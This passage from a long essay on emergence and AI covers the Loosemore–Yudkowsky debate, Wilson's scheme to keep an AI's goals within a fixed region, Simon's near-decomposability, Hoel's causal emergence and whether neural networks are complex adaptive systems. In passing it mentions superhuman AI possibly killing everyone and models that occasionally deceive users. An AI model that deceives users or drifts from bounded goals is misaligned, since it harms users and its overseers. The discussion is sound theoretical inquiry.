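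Like Goertzel, Loosemore doesn't deny that mechanisms determine behaviour, so the argument refutes neither of them. It does refute a looser idea that talk of complexity can encourage, that studying an AI's mechanisms is pointless because they have no connection with what it does. It also points to an advantage that AI researchers have over people who study ants. AI researchers can save a program's exact state, change one weight, run it again on the same input and attribute any difference in the output to that change, whereas nobody can rerun an ant colony. Such experiments may lead to an explanation, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

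### Deleting the word

During the 2005 debate, Yudkowsky asked Loosemore for one piece of technical understanding from the field that would help someone make "better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes". Loosemore thought the request missed the point, because he was offering a reason to distrust a whole approach to AI, not a rival equation. Two years later, Yudkowsky turned his complaint into an essay, *The Futility of Emergence* (2007).

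Yudkowsky accepts the statement that chemistry "emerges from" interactions between atoms, because a specific model, quantum electrodynamics, describes how. He objects to treating the noun "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He argues that the usual definition (high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements), taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains no more than saying it is not a quark.

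He proposes two tests of the word "emergent". The first is to delete it, so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". The second is to replace it with the word people used before, giving "Human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing". He asks whether either new sentence conveys any less about how intelligence behaves or fits a different set of outcomes. He thinks neither does, and calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity" because it satisfies people without telling them anything.

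The tests are a good objection to someone who says "emergence" without explaining it, but a weak one to Loosemore. He explained what he meant by the word and predicted from it that designs with Bayesian parts would run well for a while and then stall. The prediction may be wrong, but it has content, and he could have made it without the word "emergent".

Yudkowsky also compares emergence with vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. This is not quite fair to the historical emergentists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted a middle way between the vitalists, who believed in a directing principle inside the organism, and the mechanists, who thought physics and chemistry governed life completely. They rejected the vital substance but kept vital qualities that were in some sense irreducible, and those qualities are open to the same complaint.

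### What the word can still tell us

Many readers replied that "emergent" does have content, because it rules out central control. A motorway traffic jam may come from a crash further on, or from too many cars, each braking a little harder than the one in front. Calling the jam emergent means that no crash caused it. Similarly, calling a harvester ant colony's foraging rate emergent means that neither the queen nor any other ant sets it. People once believed that the queen ran a bee colony, so such claims can be informative, and they can also be false.

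This is a good reply, and it shows that the deletion test depends on the audience. The word is informative when central control is a serious alternative. Few people who discuss AI suspect that one neuron controls the brain, so they learn very little from the word in Yudkowsky's example.

About a decade after the essay, DragonGod, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, defended the word differently in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*. DragonGod thinks "emergent" is informative in the same way as "recursive" is when it describes quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it in two and then applying itself to each part. Deleting "recursive" from the description would lose information, even though nobody could write the program from that word alone. DragonGod takes "emergent" to mean that a property comes from the interaction of parts that do not have it to any degree. If consciousness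 is emergent in this sense, single neurons are not even slightly conscious. A hive mind's consciousness would not count as emergent if its members were conscious themselves.

Another user, gjm, answered that this definition lets in far too much. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be just as emergent as being able to appreciate Mozart. Being suitable for living in would also be an emergent property of a house, since its bricks lack it. Some definitions exclude the uninteresting cases by requiring "radical novelty", but gjm finds that phrase as vague as "emergent" itself. In his 1990 newsgroup post, Chalmers had similarly treated properties that the parts lack as too common to be interesting, so he preferred his narrower definition, which also requires the parts to be simple and to combine in simple ways.

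gjm's objection seems right about the definition, but the comparison with recursion survives it. A classification can be useful without being an explanation, provided it is narrow enough, and both Chalmers's definition and Bedau's are narrower than DragonGod's. gjm also suggested what would show that emergence is a real subject. If researchers at the Santa Fe Institute often found unexpected uses for one another's work in fields that look unrelated, that would be some evidence of a general theory.

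Another response is that the two sides misunderstand each other because people use "emergent" for both a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that at least one way of connecting a hundred billion neurons produces intelligence, although no single neuron is intelligent. Every human brain is an example. One bold version is that most ways of connecting them would produce intelligence, so a builder only needs enough neurons. A speaker can rely on the bold claim, then defend only the modest one when challenged.

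Another bold version is that some phenomena cannot be reduced to lower-level science, even in principle. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later LessWrong discussion, mentioned a neuroeconomics textbook that suggests this may be true of some psychological phenomena because they are "emergent". The programmer Eric Raymond, in a passage quoted in the replies to DragonGod, took the word to mean that intelligence cannot be explained using only neurons and groups of neurons. This claim is about explanation, and it could be true even if the neurons determine everything. Yudkowsky replied to Raymond that defenders of the word give it a different meaning every time. That is a reason to ask which meaning they intend, but it doesn't settle whether any of the resulting claims is true.

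### Hillis and the builder's problem

The computer designer Danny Hillis had seen the appeal of the bold claim nearly twenty years earlier, in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). He starts with snowflakes, whose symmetry follows from the forces between water molecules, though the connection is far from obvious. The same forces produce whirlpools and make water boil. Hillis writes that it would be very convenient if intelligence came from randomly connected neurons in this way, because people could then build it without understanding it, just by connecting enough artificial neurons.

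Hillis points out that a builder cannot learn from the idea of emergence how to make a thinking machine or why it would think. This point is more useful than the complaint about explanation because it applies even when the claim of emergence is true. A builder who knows that snowflakes emerge from the forces between water molecules still doesn't know which forces would produce a different shape. Hillis suspected that many people liked the idea because it is obscure. It gave them "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", since they could believe in physical causes and still deny that anyone could explain thought mechanically.

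Later in the same article, he argues that builders can get far with only a little understanding, and gives two examples. In the first, programmers simulate a fluid with imaginary particles that all have the same mass, move at the same speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulation produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence. The physicists who designed it knew which features of a fluid mattered, such as the conservation of energy, and which they could leave out.

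The second example is closer to modern AI. Hillis simulated the evolution of hundreds of thousands of programs for sorting numbers, each a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. Programs that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive and have offspring, which combined their parents' patterns, with occasional mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, the simulation had produced very efficient programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

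These programs are a clear case of mechanisms that determine behaviour in ways nobody can explain, and they show that people can sometimes still be certain such a mechanism works. By a classical theorem, a fixed pattern of comparisons that sorts every list of 0s and 1s of a given length will sort any list of that length. Someone can therefore prove that an evolved program sorts 16 numbers correctly by testing it on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s, without understanding why the program has the form it has. Sorting is an unusually favourable case, though, because everyone agrees on exactly what counts as a correct result.

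Hillis expected that if a similar process ever produced intelligence, people would not understand how it worked either. He guessed that the result would not be intelligent by itself, and that people would have to teach it human knowledge, much as they would teach a child. This would be tricky, because the artificial mind could pick up bad ideas as well as good ones.

### Wilson's answer: predict only the goals

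Wilson wrote his September 2005 post to clarify his own claims and, to a lesser extent, those of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. It is the most constructive reply to Loosemore in the debate because it sets out how little a designer might need to predict.

Wilson wanted predictability because analysis suggested to him that an AI's goals would change in highly unpredictable ways unless its designers strongly constrained them. He added that people who feel sure something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. The institute therefore required that the system's goals always stay within a certain region. Wilson did not need to predict particular actions or thoughts, and agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible. Any amount of emergence was acceptable within those limits, though he expected less of it than most people did.

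The requirement can be stated mathematically. Let gₜ be the system's goals after t changes to itself, and let R be the set of acceptable goals. Suppose g₀ is in R, and no change the system can make leads from a goal inside R to one outside it. Then gₜ is in R for every t, whichever changes the system chooses. The ant equation has the same kind of guarantee. Nobody can predict the rate of departures, but the rule prevents it from falling below α_min.

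To get such a guarantee for a large system, Wilson proposed restricting how components can interact when combined. Any set of "rational" components in a rational framework would then form a rational system, though he did not have space to fully define the specific sense in which he used the word. Double-entry bookkeeping is an example of a property that survives combination. Every transaction adds equal amounts to the debit and credit sides, so the ledger balances after any number of transactions, even though nobody can foresee the firm's profits. Wilson similarly argued that there are "kinds of Complexity", so a system can be complex in some respects and not in others, and he thought plenty of existing technology was already like that.

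This directly challenges Loosemore, because Wilson wanted to build the kind of complex system that Loosemore had said would be a freak, one with the same kind of order in its parts and in the whole. Bookkeeping shows that the general idea is not freakish. But the two units that drove each other to near-certainty about rain show that good parts are not enough, because the result also depends on the rules for connecting them. Wilson would have to find rules that prevent such failures and still let a system learn concepts nobody has given it.

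To Wilson, work by Yudkowsky and others made it seem probable that the goals of an AI of any design could be kept in bounds if computing power were unlimited. The critical question was whether any design that met the theory's demands could run on a real computer, and he knew of nobody else working on it. The system would have to be Bayesian throughout and "causally clean", which made powerful techniques he knew, such as improved genetic algorithms and neural networks whose connections change, hard or impossible to use. He had since come to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but this was only his opinion, and he was still working on a demonstration. If the project proved impossible, he would accept that researchers should go ahead with the best methods that give no firm guarantees, or perhaps try to enhance human intelligence first. He objected to people who declared it impossible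 without trying hard, and suspected that many of them wanted to get on with the "fun stuff" of designing an AI.

To Wilson, it seemed entirely possible to build a general intelligence by a method other than his own, "using 'emergence', given enough brute force, neuroscience and/or luck". He thought this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. He accepted that the brain is a complex system but called it a "horrible mess", and thought an AI that closely imitated it was likely to be unfriendly too. Loosemore, by contrast, advised staying close to the human design. Wilson also believed, with less confidence, that any superhuman AI would eventually reorganise itself on a rational basis, and that a rational design was the better route even apart from safety.

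Wilson also separated the question of how to keep an AI's goals fixed from the question of which goals to give it. He supported Yudkowsky's work on the first and wished Yudkowsky would publish more of it, but doubted his ideas on the second. He thought complexity theory had produced a lot of hype, a little interesting mathematics and very few useful predictions in other fields. He said this view came from the science press and that evidence could easily change it, and he treated it as a side issue.

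Wilson's central point is sound, for the same reason that anyone can prove a limit on a pendulum's swing without a formula for its motion. But his plan assumes that an AI has goals in a form that designers can inspect and constrain. That is reasonable for a hand-written system, but much less so for one that acquires its goals in training. Keeping goals within bounds is also not quite enough for safety, since a system with good goals can still do harm by mistake. Developers eventually succeeded with the brute force he warned about, building today's leading AI systems with neural networks and enormous amounts of computing, and nobody has built a general AI to his specification. Whether anyone can verify such limits for existing systems is a separate question.

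### Understandable in principle, but not yet understood

Twenty years after the mailing-list debate, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the optimistic half of this position in online supplements to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One supplement, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, answers "Probably". They write that researchers have worked out how a small network does addition, and that some AIs say 9.11 is greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. But nobody knows exactly why language models make the chess moves they do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs work too consistently, in too many areas, for it to be chance, so there must be reasons for people to discover.

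This argument goes further than the determination argument, which applies equally to a program that plays chess and one that produces gibberish. Consistent success suggests that some pattern in the mechanisms accounts for it, but does not show that the pattern is simple enough for a person to grasp. The longer supplement, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, gives four reasons for thinking that intelligence is simple enough to grasp.

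The first argument is that people who declare something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. In 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to belief in a "vital principle", but biochemistry later explained much of what had seemed to need one. That record is a good reason to distrust claims that intelligence is a permanent mystery. It is less relevant to Loosemore, who thought researchers could learn how minds work by experiment and denied only that they could derive it. Claims that something has no general formula have been right much more often, and mathematicians have proved some of them.

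Their second reason is that intelligence shows regularities. Humans invented nuclear reactors with brains that had evolved to chip handaxes, without growing a special region for it. If every task needed its own machinery, as a bee's brain suits it to building hives but not dams, there might be no general principles to find. This is good evidence that such principles exist, but not that the parts will explain them. Loosemore also began with regularities, and he thought nobody could derive them from the parts.

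Third, they point to a gap in what scientists know about people. Neuroscientists can describe single neurons, and anyone can say that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but little is known about the level between. Yet your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so your behaviour must have some structure that can be found without simulating every neuron. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, again and again, which is about as close as a person comes to a program restarted from the same state. But the nurse, the room and the patient's neurons are never exactly the same twice, and if every small difference grew, the joke would change. Whatever produces the joke must therefore be stable as well as determined, which makes it a promising target for explanation.

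The fourth reason, and the main one for Yudkowsky and Soares, is that there has already been progress. They ask why Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism count as a simpler explanation than "My neighbor is a witch; she did it!" One answer they cite is called minimum message length. It tells a reasoner to choose the hypothesis H that gives the smallest total for

length of H + length of the evidence when described with the help of H

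The witch hypothesis is very short, but it fits any event equally well, so it doesn't shorten the description of what happened. Maxwell's equations take longer to state, but they shorten the description of a vast number of observations. If we measure length as the negative logarithm of probability, the hypothesis that Bayes's theorem makes most probable is the one with the smallest total when we add its own length to the length of the observations described with its help. This is real understanding of what good reasoning is, but it gives us a standard for judging a design rather than the design itself, as lift does in Yudkowsky's earlier comparison with aeroplanes.

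Their other example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was better than any human at chess, and programmers can say what each piece of its code does, so a system doesn't have to be opaque to outperform people. Loosemore could answer that Deep Blue's programmers had supplied all its concepts, and that he had predicted trouble only when a system has to form its own.

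Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a trained language model may have no complete description that is also short, because the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand places in the network. The model might still be hard to understand after decades of study. They compare it to a burning log: people may never be able to say which fragment of wood will become the first ember to drift west, but they understand what fire is and how to make and control it. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves open which facts about an AI are as unpredictable as the embers. Whether a model will ever deceive its users might follow from general principles, or it might depend on details that no general theory of intelligence covers.

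They do not base the book's warning on any of this. They write that a superhuman AI might still kill everyone even if nobody could ever understand it. Whether intelligence can be understood matters to them mainly for deciding what should happen if governments and companies stop racing to build such an AI. If it can, people could in principle develop a mature science of intelligence and use it to make a superintelligence safe. They think this is probably possible, but that humanity is nowhere near doing it.

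## The case for theories of the whole system

The comparison with fire also suggests a third position. People made and controlled fire long before anyone knew about molecules, because the facts they relied on, such as that a fire needs fuel and air, hold for almost any log. Some scientists and philosophers think many complex systems are like this. They accept that mechanisms determine behaviour, but expect the useful laws to connect a few properties of the whole system and to keep holding when the parts change. Such a law would let someone predict or explain what an AI does without working it out from the weights.

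Some laws of this kind are very simple. Anyone can predict a lone glider's path across a Life board without tracking individual cells. The equation for harvester ants uses the rates at which ants return and leave, without representing individual ants.

### More is different

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepts that the same fundamental laws control everything, including the workings of our minds. But he rejects the "constructionist converse", the idea that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the rest of science. He writes that each level of organisation needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", and that finding them takes as much creativity as the level below did. He therefore concludes that psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry.

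His main evidence is broken symmetry. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and the forces between atoms tend to align neighbours but favour neither direction. When the magnet is cold enough, most atoms end up pointing the same way, so the magnet as a whole has a direction even though the forces favour none. Anderson (1991) later described this as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon the symmetry of the forces that govern it.

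The magnet shows clearly that a system's behaviour need not resemble its mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that nobody can derive the behaviour from the mechanisms, because physicists have proved for some simple models that the atoms must line up at low temperatures. Anderson can fairly say that somebody had to think of asking about the direction of the whole magnet, and that nothing in the rule for a pair of atoms suggests the question.

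### Rooms and cubicles

Ten years earlier, Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped to found AI research, had asked why people manage to understand any complex systems at all. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) wrote that someone can be a reductionist in principle and a "pragmatic holist" in practice, because inferring the whole from the parts is not trivial. He thought people can often understand complex systems because many are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups and interact much more strongly within a group than between groups.

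His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the building as a whole takes days. The smallest version has two rooms with two cubicles each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures in room A, and b₁ and b₂ those in room B. Heat passes through a partition at a rate r for each degree of difference, and through the wall between a₂ and b₁ at a much smaller rate ε. Then

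rate of change of a₁ = r(a₂ − a₁)

rate of change of a₂ = r(a₁ − a₂) + ε(b₁ − a₂)

Adding the two equations makes the r terms cancel. Once each room has more or less evened out, a₂ is close to the room's average temperature, A, and b₁ is close to the other room's average, B. This leaves

rate of change of A = (ε/2)(B − A)

If r is 1 per hour and ε is 0.01 per hour, differences within a room halve about every 20 minutes, and differences between the rooms halve about every three days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. Replacing four temperatures with two averages is coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states into fewer, larger ones so that fewer variables describe the whole. The new law does not contain r, so it would stay the same even if thinner partitions doubled r.

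Simon also had a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems to be common. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, so she loses little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which still supports his point.) He concludes that most complex things in nature are hierarchies because only hierarchies have had time to evolve. The argument is good for things that come together piece by piece, but weaker for systems whose parts all change at once.

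### One state, many mechanisms

Philosophers reached a similar view by thinking about minds. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be the same thing as one kind of brain state, since an octopus can presumably be in pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science other than physics. A law of economics about money holds whether people pay with coins, banknotes or cheques, and a physical description of all these would be a long list of things with little in common. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for cases like these, where the same kind of thing can take different physical forms.

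If Putnam and Fodor are right, a law can be short when stated for the whole system but unmanageably long when stated for its parts, which is a strong reason to look for it at the level of the whole. But systems that realise the same state through different mechanisms may behave alike only up to a point. For example, cheques and coins are both money, but only a cheque can bounce. A law about money has to leave out such differences, so it fails wherever they matter.

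### Replacing many variables with a few

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply this way of thinking to AI in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They treat emergence as replacing many variables with a few that suffice. A molecule-by-molecule account of a fluid needs a position and a momentum for every molecule, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, so someone who knows the bulk quantities gains almost nothing by also learning the molecular details. For the same reason, engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics.

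Their minimum test for emergence is a coarse-graining together with a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Neither suddenness nor surprise is part of it. They object that AI researchers mostly use the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, or that nobody trained a model to have. Beyond the minimum, they list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

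- *Scaling.* Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simple description.
- *Criticality.* The system changes abruptly as some quantity varies, as water does when it freezes, and its new state calls for a new description.
- *Compression.* The system forms compressed representations of its own and uses them to work better.
- *Novel bases.* The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build the patterns it encounters.
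- *Generalisation.* Abilities acquired on one task help with different tasks.

The list mixes two ideas, and a system can fit one without the other. Scaling and criticality concern how simply a scientist can describe the system, while compression and novel bases concern what the system does internally. For example, a fluid has a simple description but represents nothing, and a network might represent a chessboard compactly but still play in a way that no simple law predicts.

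Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence in physics from "knowledge-in" emergence in systems that learn. Quartz is an example of the first kind. It produces a voltage when someone squeezes it, although each atom follows simple rules and nobody designed the effect. Brains, economies and language models belong to the second kind, because they take in structure from a complicated environment and learning adjusts each part individually. In these systems, impressive behaviour is poor evidence of emergence, because training may have put it there bit by bit. Anyone who claims emergence has to identify both a local mechanism and the global property it produces. In a flock, for example, each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and this local mechanism produces the global property that the flock avoids obstacles together.

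This demand for evidence is sensible, but the authors also write that they would "hardly describe the behavior as emergent" if extensive training had programmed it. That is hard to reconcile with their own minimum test, because whether a few variables suffice to predict a system depends on how the system works now, whatever its history. They partly concede this when they say that all engineered systems need to screen off irrelevant details, even though people rarely call such systems emergent.

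They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it cannot adapt its method for one kind of problem to another. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. Physicists, for example, use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. On this view, intelligence means doing more with less, so a system that covers more problems only by adding machinery is capable but not intelligent.

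They conclude that emergent intelligence in language models is unproven and that there is "little reason to expect" it, since training has mostly rewarded benchmark performance in networks with vast numbers of parameters. They find the evidence for emergent capability provocative but incomplete. One network, trained only on the moves of the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board, but a later study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on a type of image-processing network, in which the statistics of the weights changed form at the same point as performance began to improve.

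Language models have become far more capable since then, and they have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. This removes one of Krakauer and colleagues' reasons for doubt, because they list memorised training data as a possible explanation of what models can do, and no model can memorise a proof that nobody has written. New proofs also weaken their comparison of models with calculators, since engineers build each function of a calculator for a type of problem they already know how to solve. The proofs do not directly refute the verdict, however, because Krakauer and colleagues expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators do in arithmetic, and a correct proof does not show whether the system found it with a few powerful ideas or an enormous amount of search.

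The rest of the verdict depends largely on defining intelligence to include efficiency. Efficiency is a legitimate subject of research, but someone who wants to know what an AI might do has more reason to care about its capabilities than about how efficiently it produces them.

One contrast the authors draw between people and language models was doubtful from the start. In a study they cite, monkeys and people both learned by trial and error to infer an unstated context, and a person could also acquire the same pattern of brain activity within minutes from a spoken explanation. The authors write that nobody has shown anything like this in a language model. Yet users often get a model to do an unfamiliar task by describing it in a sentence or two, with no change to the weights. Researchers can investigate whether the description reorganises the model's internal activity in a comparable way.

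### Causal emergence

Krakauer and colleagues ask only that a description of the whole be good enough, but the neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks it can be better than a complete description of the parts. He is responding to an argument, made famous by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that if the activity of your neurons is already enough to make your arm move, your intention seems to contribute nothing.

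Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures the strength of a system's causal connections by its effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state provides about the next one:

effective information = H(next state) − H(next state, given the starting state)

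H stands for uncertainty. If n outcomes are equally likely, H is log₂ n bits. Hoel's example has four states, and each row below gives the probabilities of the next state:

```
            to 1   to 2   to 3   to 4
from 1      1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 2      1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 3      1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 4       0      0      0      1
```

If each starting state is chosen a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in state 4 removes all of this uncertainty, while knowing that it started in state 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

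We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than for the full description. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

Hoel compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. Suppose someone sends messages by setting the system's state, and a receiver sees only the next state. If the sender uses all four states, the receiver cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, so each message carries less than the 2 bits it appears to. Using only A and B sends 1 bit at a time with no errors. The effect also occurs in deterministic systems, which matters for software because it is often deterministic. He describes a network of six logic gates whose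 effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after grouping, because many of its detailed states lead to the same next state.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, answers that the gain is a "normalization issue". Choosing the four detailed states equally often means choosing A three-quarters of the time, but Hoel's second calculation chooses A only half the time. The gain disappears when the weights match. With A at ¾ and B at ¼, the grouped system has 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed system. If the experimenter instead chooses states 1, 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, both systems have 1 bit. Aaronson adds that this has to be so, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the grouped one and therefore cannot be worse at predicting. He is happy to say that he scratched his nose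 because it itched, but denies that this poses any difficulty for reductionism.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object that the equal weights are not part of the system. They add that Hoel's method can group states with different effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, although it combines two kinds that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. Hoel's method gives a definite answer only by averaging over the possibilities with equal weights.

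In defence, Hoel argues that an experimenter who tests a light switch compares up with down, and does not weight each position by the number of ways its atoms could be arranged. That is reasonable for a switch, but it makes the gain depend partly on what people choose to do to a system, so the gain is hard to count as a fact about the system alone.

Hoel, in *Now published*, a post for general readers, concedes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to a particular next state, and specificity is high when different states rarely lead to the same one. A description's score is

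determinism + specificity − 1

Hoel still recommends equal weights but no longer needs them to find emergence. In the four-state example, the detailed description has a determinism of 1 − 1.19/2 ≈ 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.41. The grouped description scores higher under both weightings, with 1 for equal weights and 0.81 for Aaronson's matching weights.

This answers Aaronson's objection as stated, but the gain comes from how the score is calculated. The score is the information in bits divided by the maximum that the number of states allows. With matching weights, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, but the detailed one could have carried 2 and the grouped one only 1. The grouped description therefore uses a larger share of its capacity without predicting more. Hoel himself distinguishes prediction from causation. His measure is best understood as a guide to which description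 gives the cleanest account of what leads to what, which is useful to someone who wants an explanation.

The revision also spreads causal contributions over several levels, whereas the first version picked out just one. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the revision to every possible way of grouping a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings, and a grouping chosen at random is "often junk". In one six-state system, the full description scores 0.63, one way of grouping the states lowers this to 0.13 and another raises it to 0.84. Coarse-graining therefore helps only with some groupings, which a researcher has to find.

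So far, this work consists mostly of small demonstrations. Jansma and Hoel assume they know every transition probability, and their largest systems have 40 states. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's earlier measures to protein networks from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. Hoel suggests using the new theory to study neural networks, but those have far too many states to group by trial and error.

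### Where laws of the whole stop

A law about a whole system applies only under the conditions in which it was found. Simon notes that the simple theory of gases works if the gas is not too dense, because molecules in a dense gas affect one another too much. Similarly, the glider stops moving steadily when it hits something, and the ant equation can fail on a dry day.

Sometimes a system's behaviour under one set of conditions gives no sign of how it will behave under others. The three-neuron network described earlier tests whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. A second network does the same job by computing x − y and y − x, replacing negative results with zero and adding the two values. The networks agree whenever each input is 0 or 1, but if both inputs are ½, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Someone who had tried only 0s and 1s would have a law that was true of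 both networks and no reason to suspect that they differed.

A given behaviour may also have no useful law. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) gives two requirements for a usable grouping of states: the groups must reproduce how the system changes, and each must represent its detailed states well enough. Even a system with three states may have no useful grouping. Suppose it goes from state 1 to 2, then to 3 and back to 1, and someone groups 1 and 2 as A. A is followed by A if the system was in state 1, but by state 3 if it was in state 2, so the grouped description cannot predict every step, although the full description can. Grouping any other pair fails in the same way, and grouping all three states leaves nothing to predict.

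Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among thinkable systems, though he found them common in nature. He also suspected that if important systems exist without that structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The success of fluid dynamics and similar theories is therefore a biased guide to how often such theories exist, because scientists write textbooks about the cases that worked. Intelligence may also have such a theory, but this has to be shown for each behaviour of interest. For example, a law that predicts how often a model answers correctly might leave out the details that make the model deceive someone on rare occasions.

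Someone who knows the mechanisms may be able to predict when a law of the whole system will fail. The derivation for the two rooms requires r to be much larger than ε, so anyone who has followed it knows that the law will fail if someone opens a door between the rooms. Someone who found the law only by reading thermometers would not know this, and people who know an AI only by its behaviour are in much the same position.

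## How well neural networks fit the frame

Loosemore's argument depends on the premise that an intelligent machine would be a complex adaptive system, meaning one with many interacting parts that change in response to one another and to their environment. Nobody could check this in 2005, but neural networks now do much of what he had in mind, so we can compare them with the definition. How well they fit depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A network in training fits well, as does a population of AI agents and people. A finished network that answers questions, which is what most people mean by "an AI", fits much less well.

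### Weights that adjust to one another

In training, the parts that change are the weights. A network with only two of them is enough to show how they respond to each other. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and training is supposed to make the output equal the input, so w₁w₂ should end up as 1. If the input is always 1 and the error is half the square of the difference between output and input, each step of training makes these changes:

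change in w₁ = s(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

change in w₂ = s(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Here s sets the size of the steps. Suppose s is 0.5 and w₁ starts at 0.5. If w₂ starts at 1, the first step raises w₁ to 0.75. If w₂ starts at −1, the same step lowers w₁ to −0.25. Training succeeds either way, but it ends with two positive weights in the first case and two negative weights in the second. The right value for w₁ therefore depends on w₂. In a large network, each weight adapts to a vast number of others in this way.

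Training a neural network is close to Holland's picture of adaptation. In his classifier system, credit for a reward passes back along the chain of rules that led to it, much as training passes the error back through the layers to every weight. But unlike an ant colony, training has a form of central direction, because the developers choose a single measure of error and every weight moves to reduce it. A weight has no separate score to improve, whereas a trader can profit at the market's expense. The environment is also unusually passive when the training examples are fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning fits the frame better, because the network receives rewards for its actions, and those actions partly determine what it encounters next.

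### The same network with its weights fixed

Developers usually freeze a network's weights once training ends. The neurons still pass numbers to one another, but the rule each one follows no longer changes. If the definition requires parts to change how they respond, as Holland's agents do, the network no longer fits it. The network still fits if a change of state is enough, but so do the Game of Life and a pocket calculator.

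The network's behaviour as a whole still adapts to the text in its context. A language model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier output, before it produces the next piece of text. If a user defines an invented word, the model will use it correctly for the rest of the conversation, but the definition does not carry over to the next one. Some programs make the adaptation last longer by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations, but the lasting change is in the notes rather than in the network.

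An argument that relies on parts adapting to one another doesn't apply directly to a frozen network. But fixed rules don't necessarily make a system's behaviour easy to predict. The cells in Conway's Game of Life follow fixed rules, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the fate of the R-pentomino pattern. Freezing does have a practical benefit, because people use the same network that they tested, whereas an ecosystem keeps changing.

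Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems because their weights and layers evolve together. This happens during training, but it leaves traces in the network after the weights are frozen. Steinhardt notes, for example, that networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse. Someone who disables one copy may see no effect and wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

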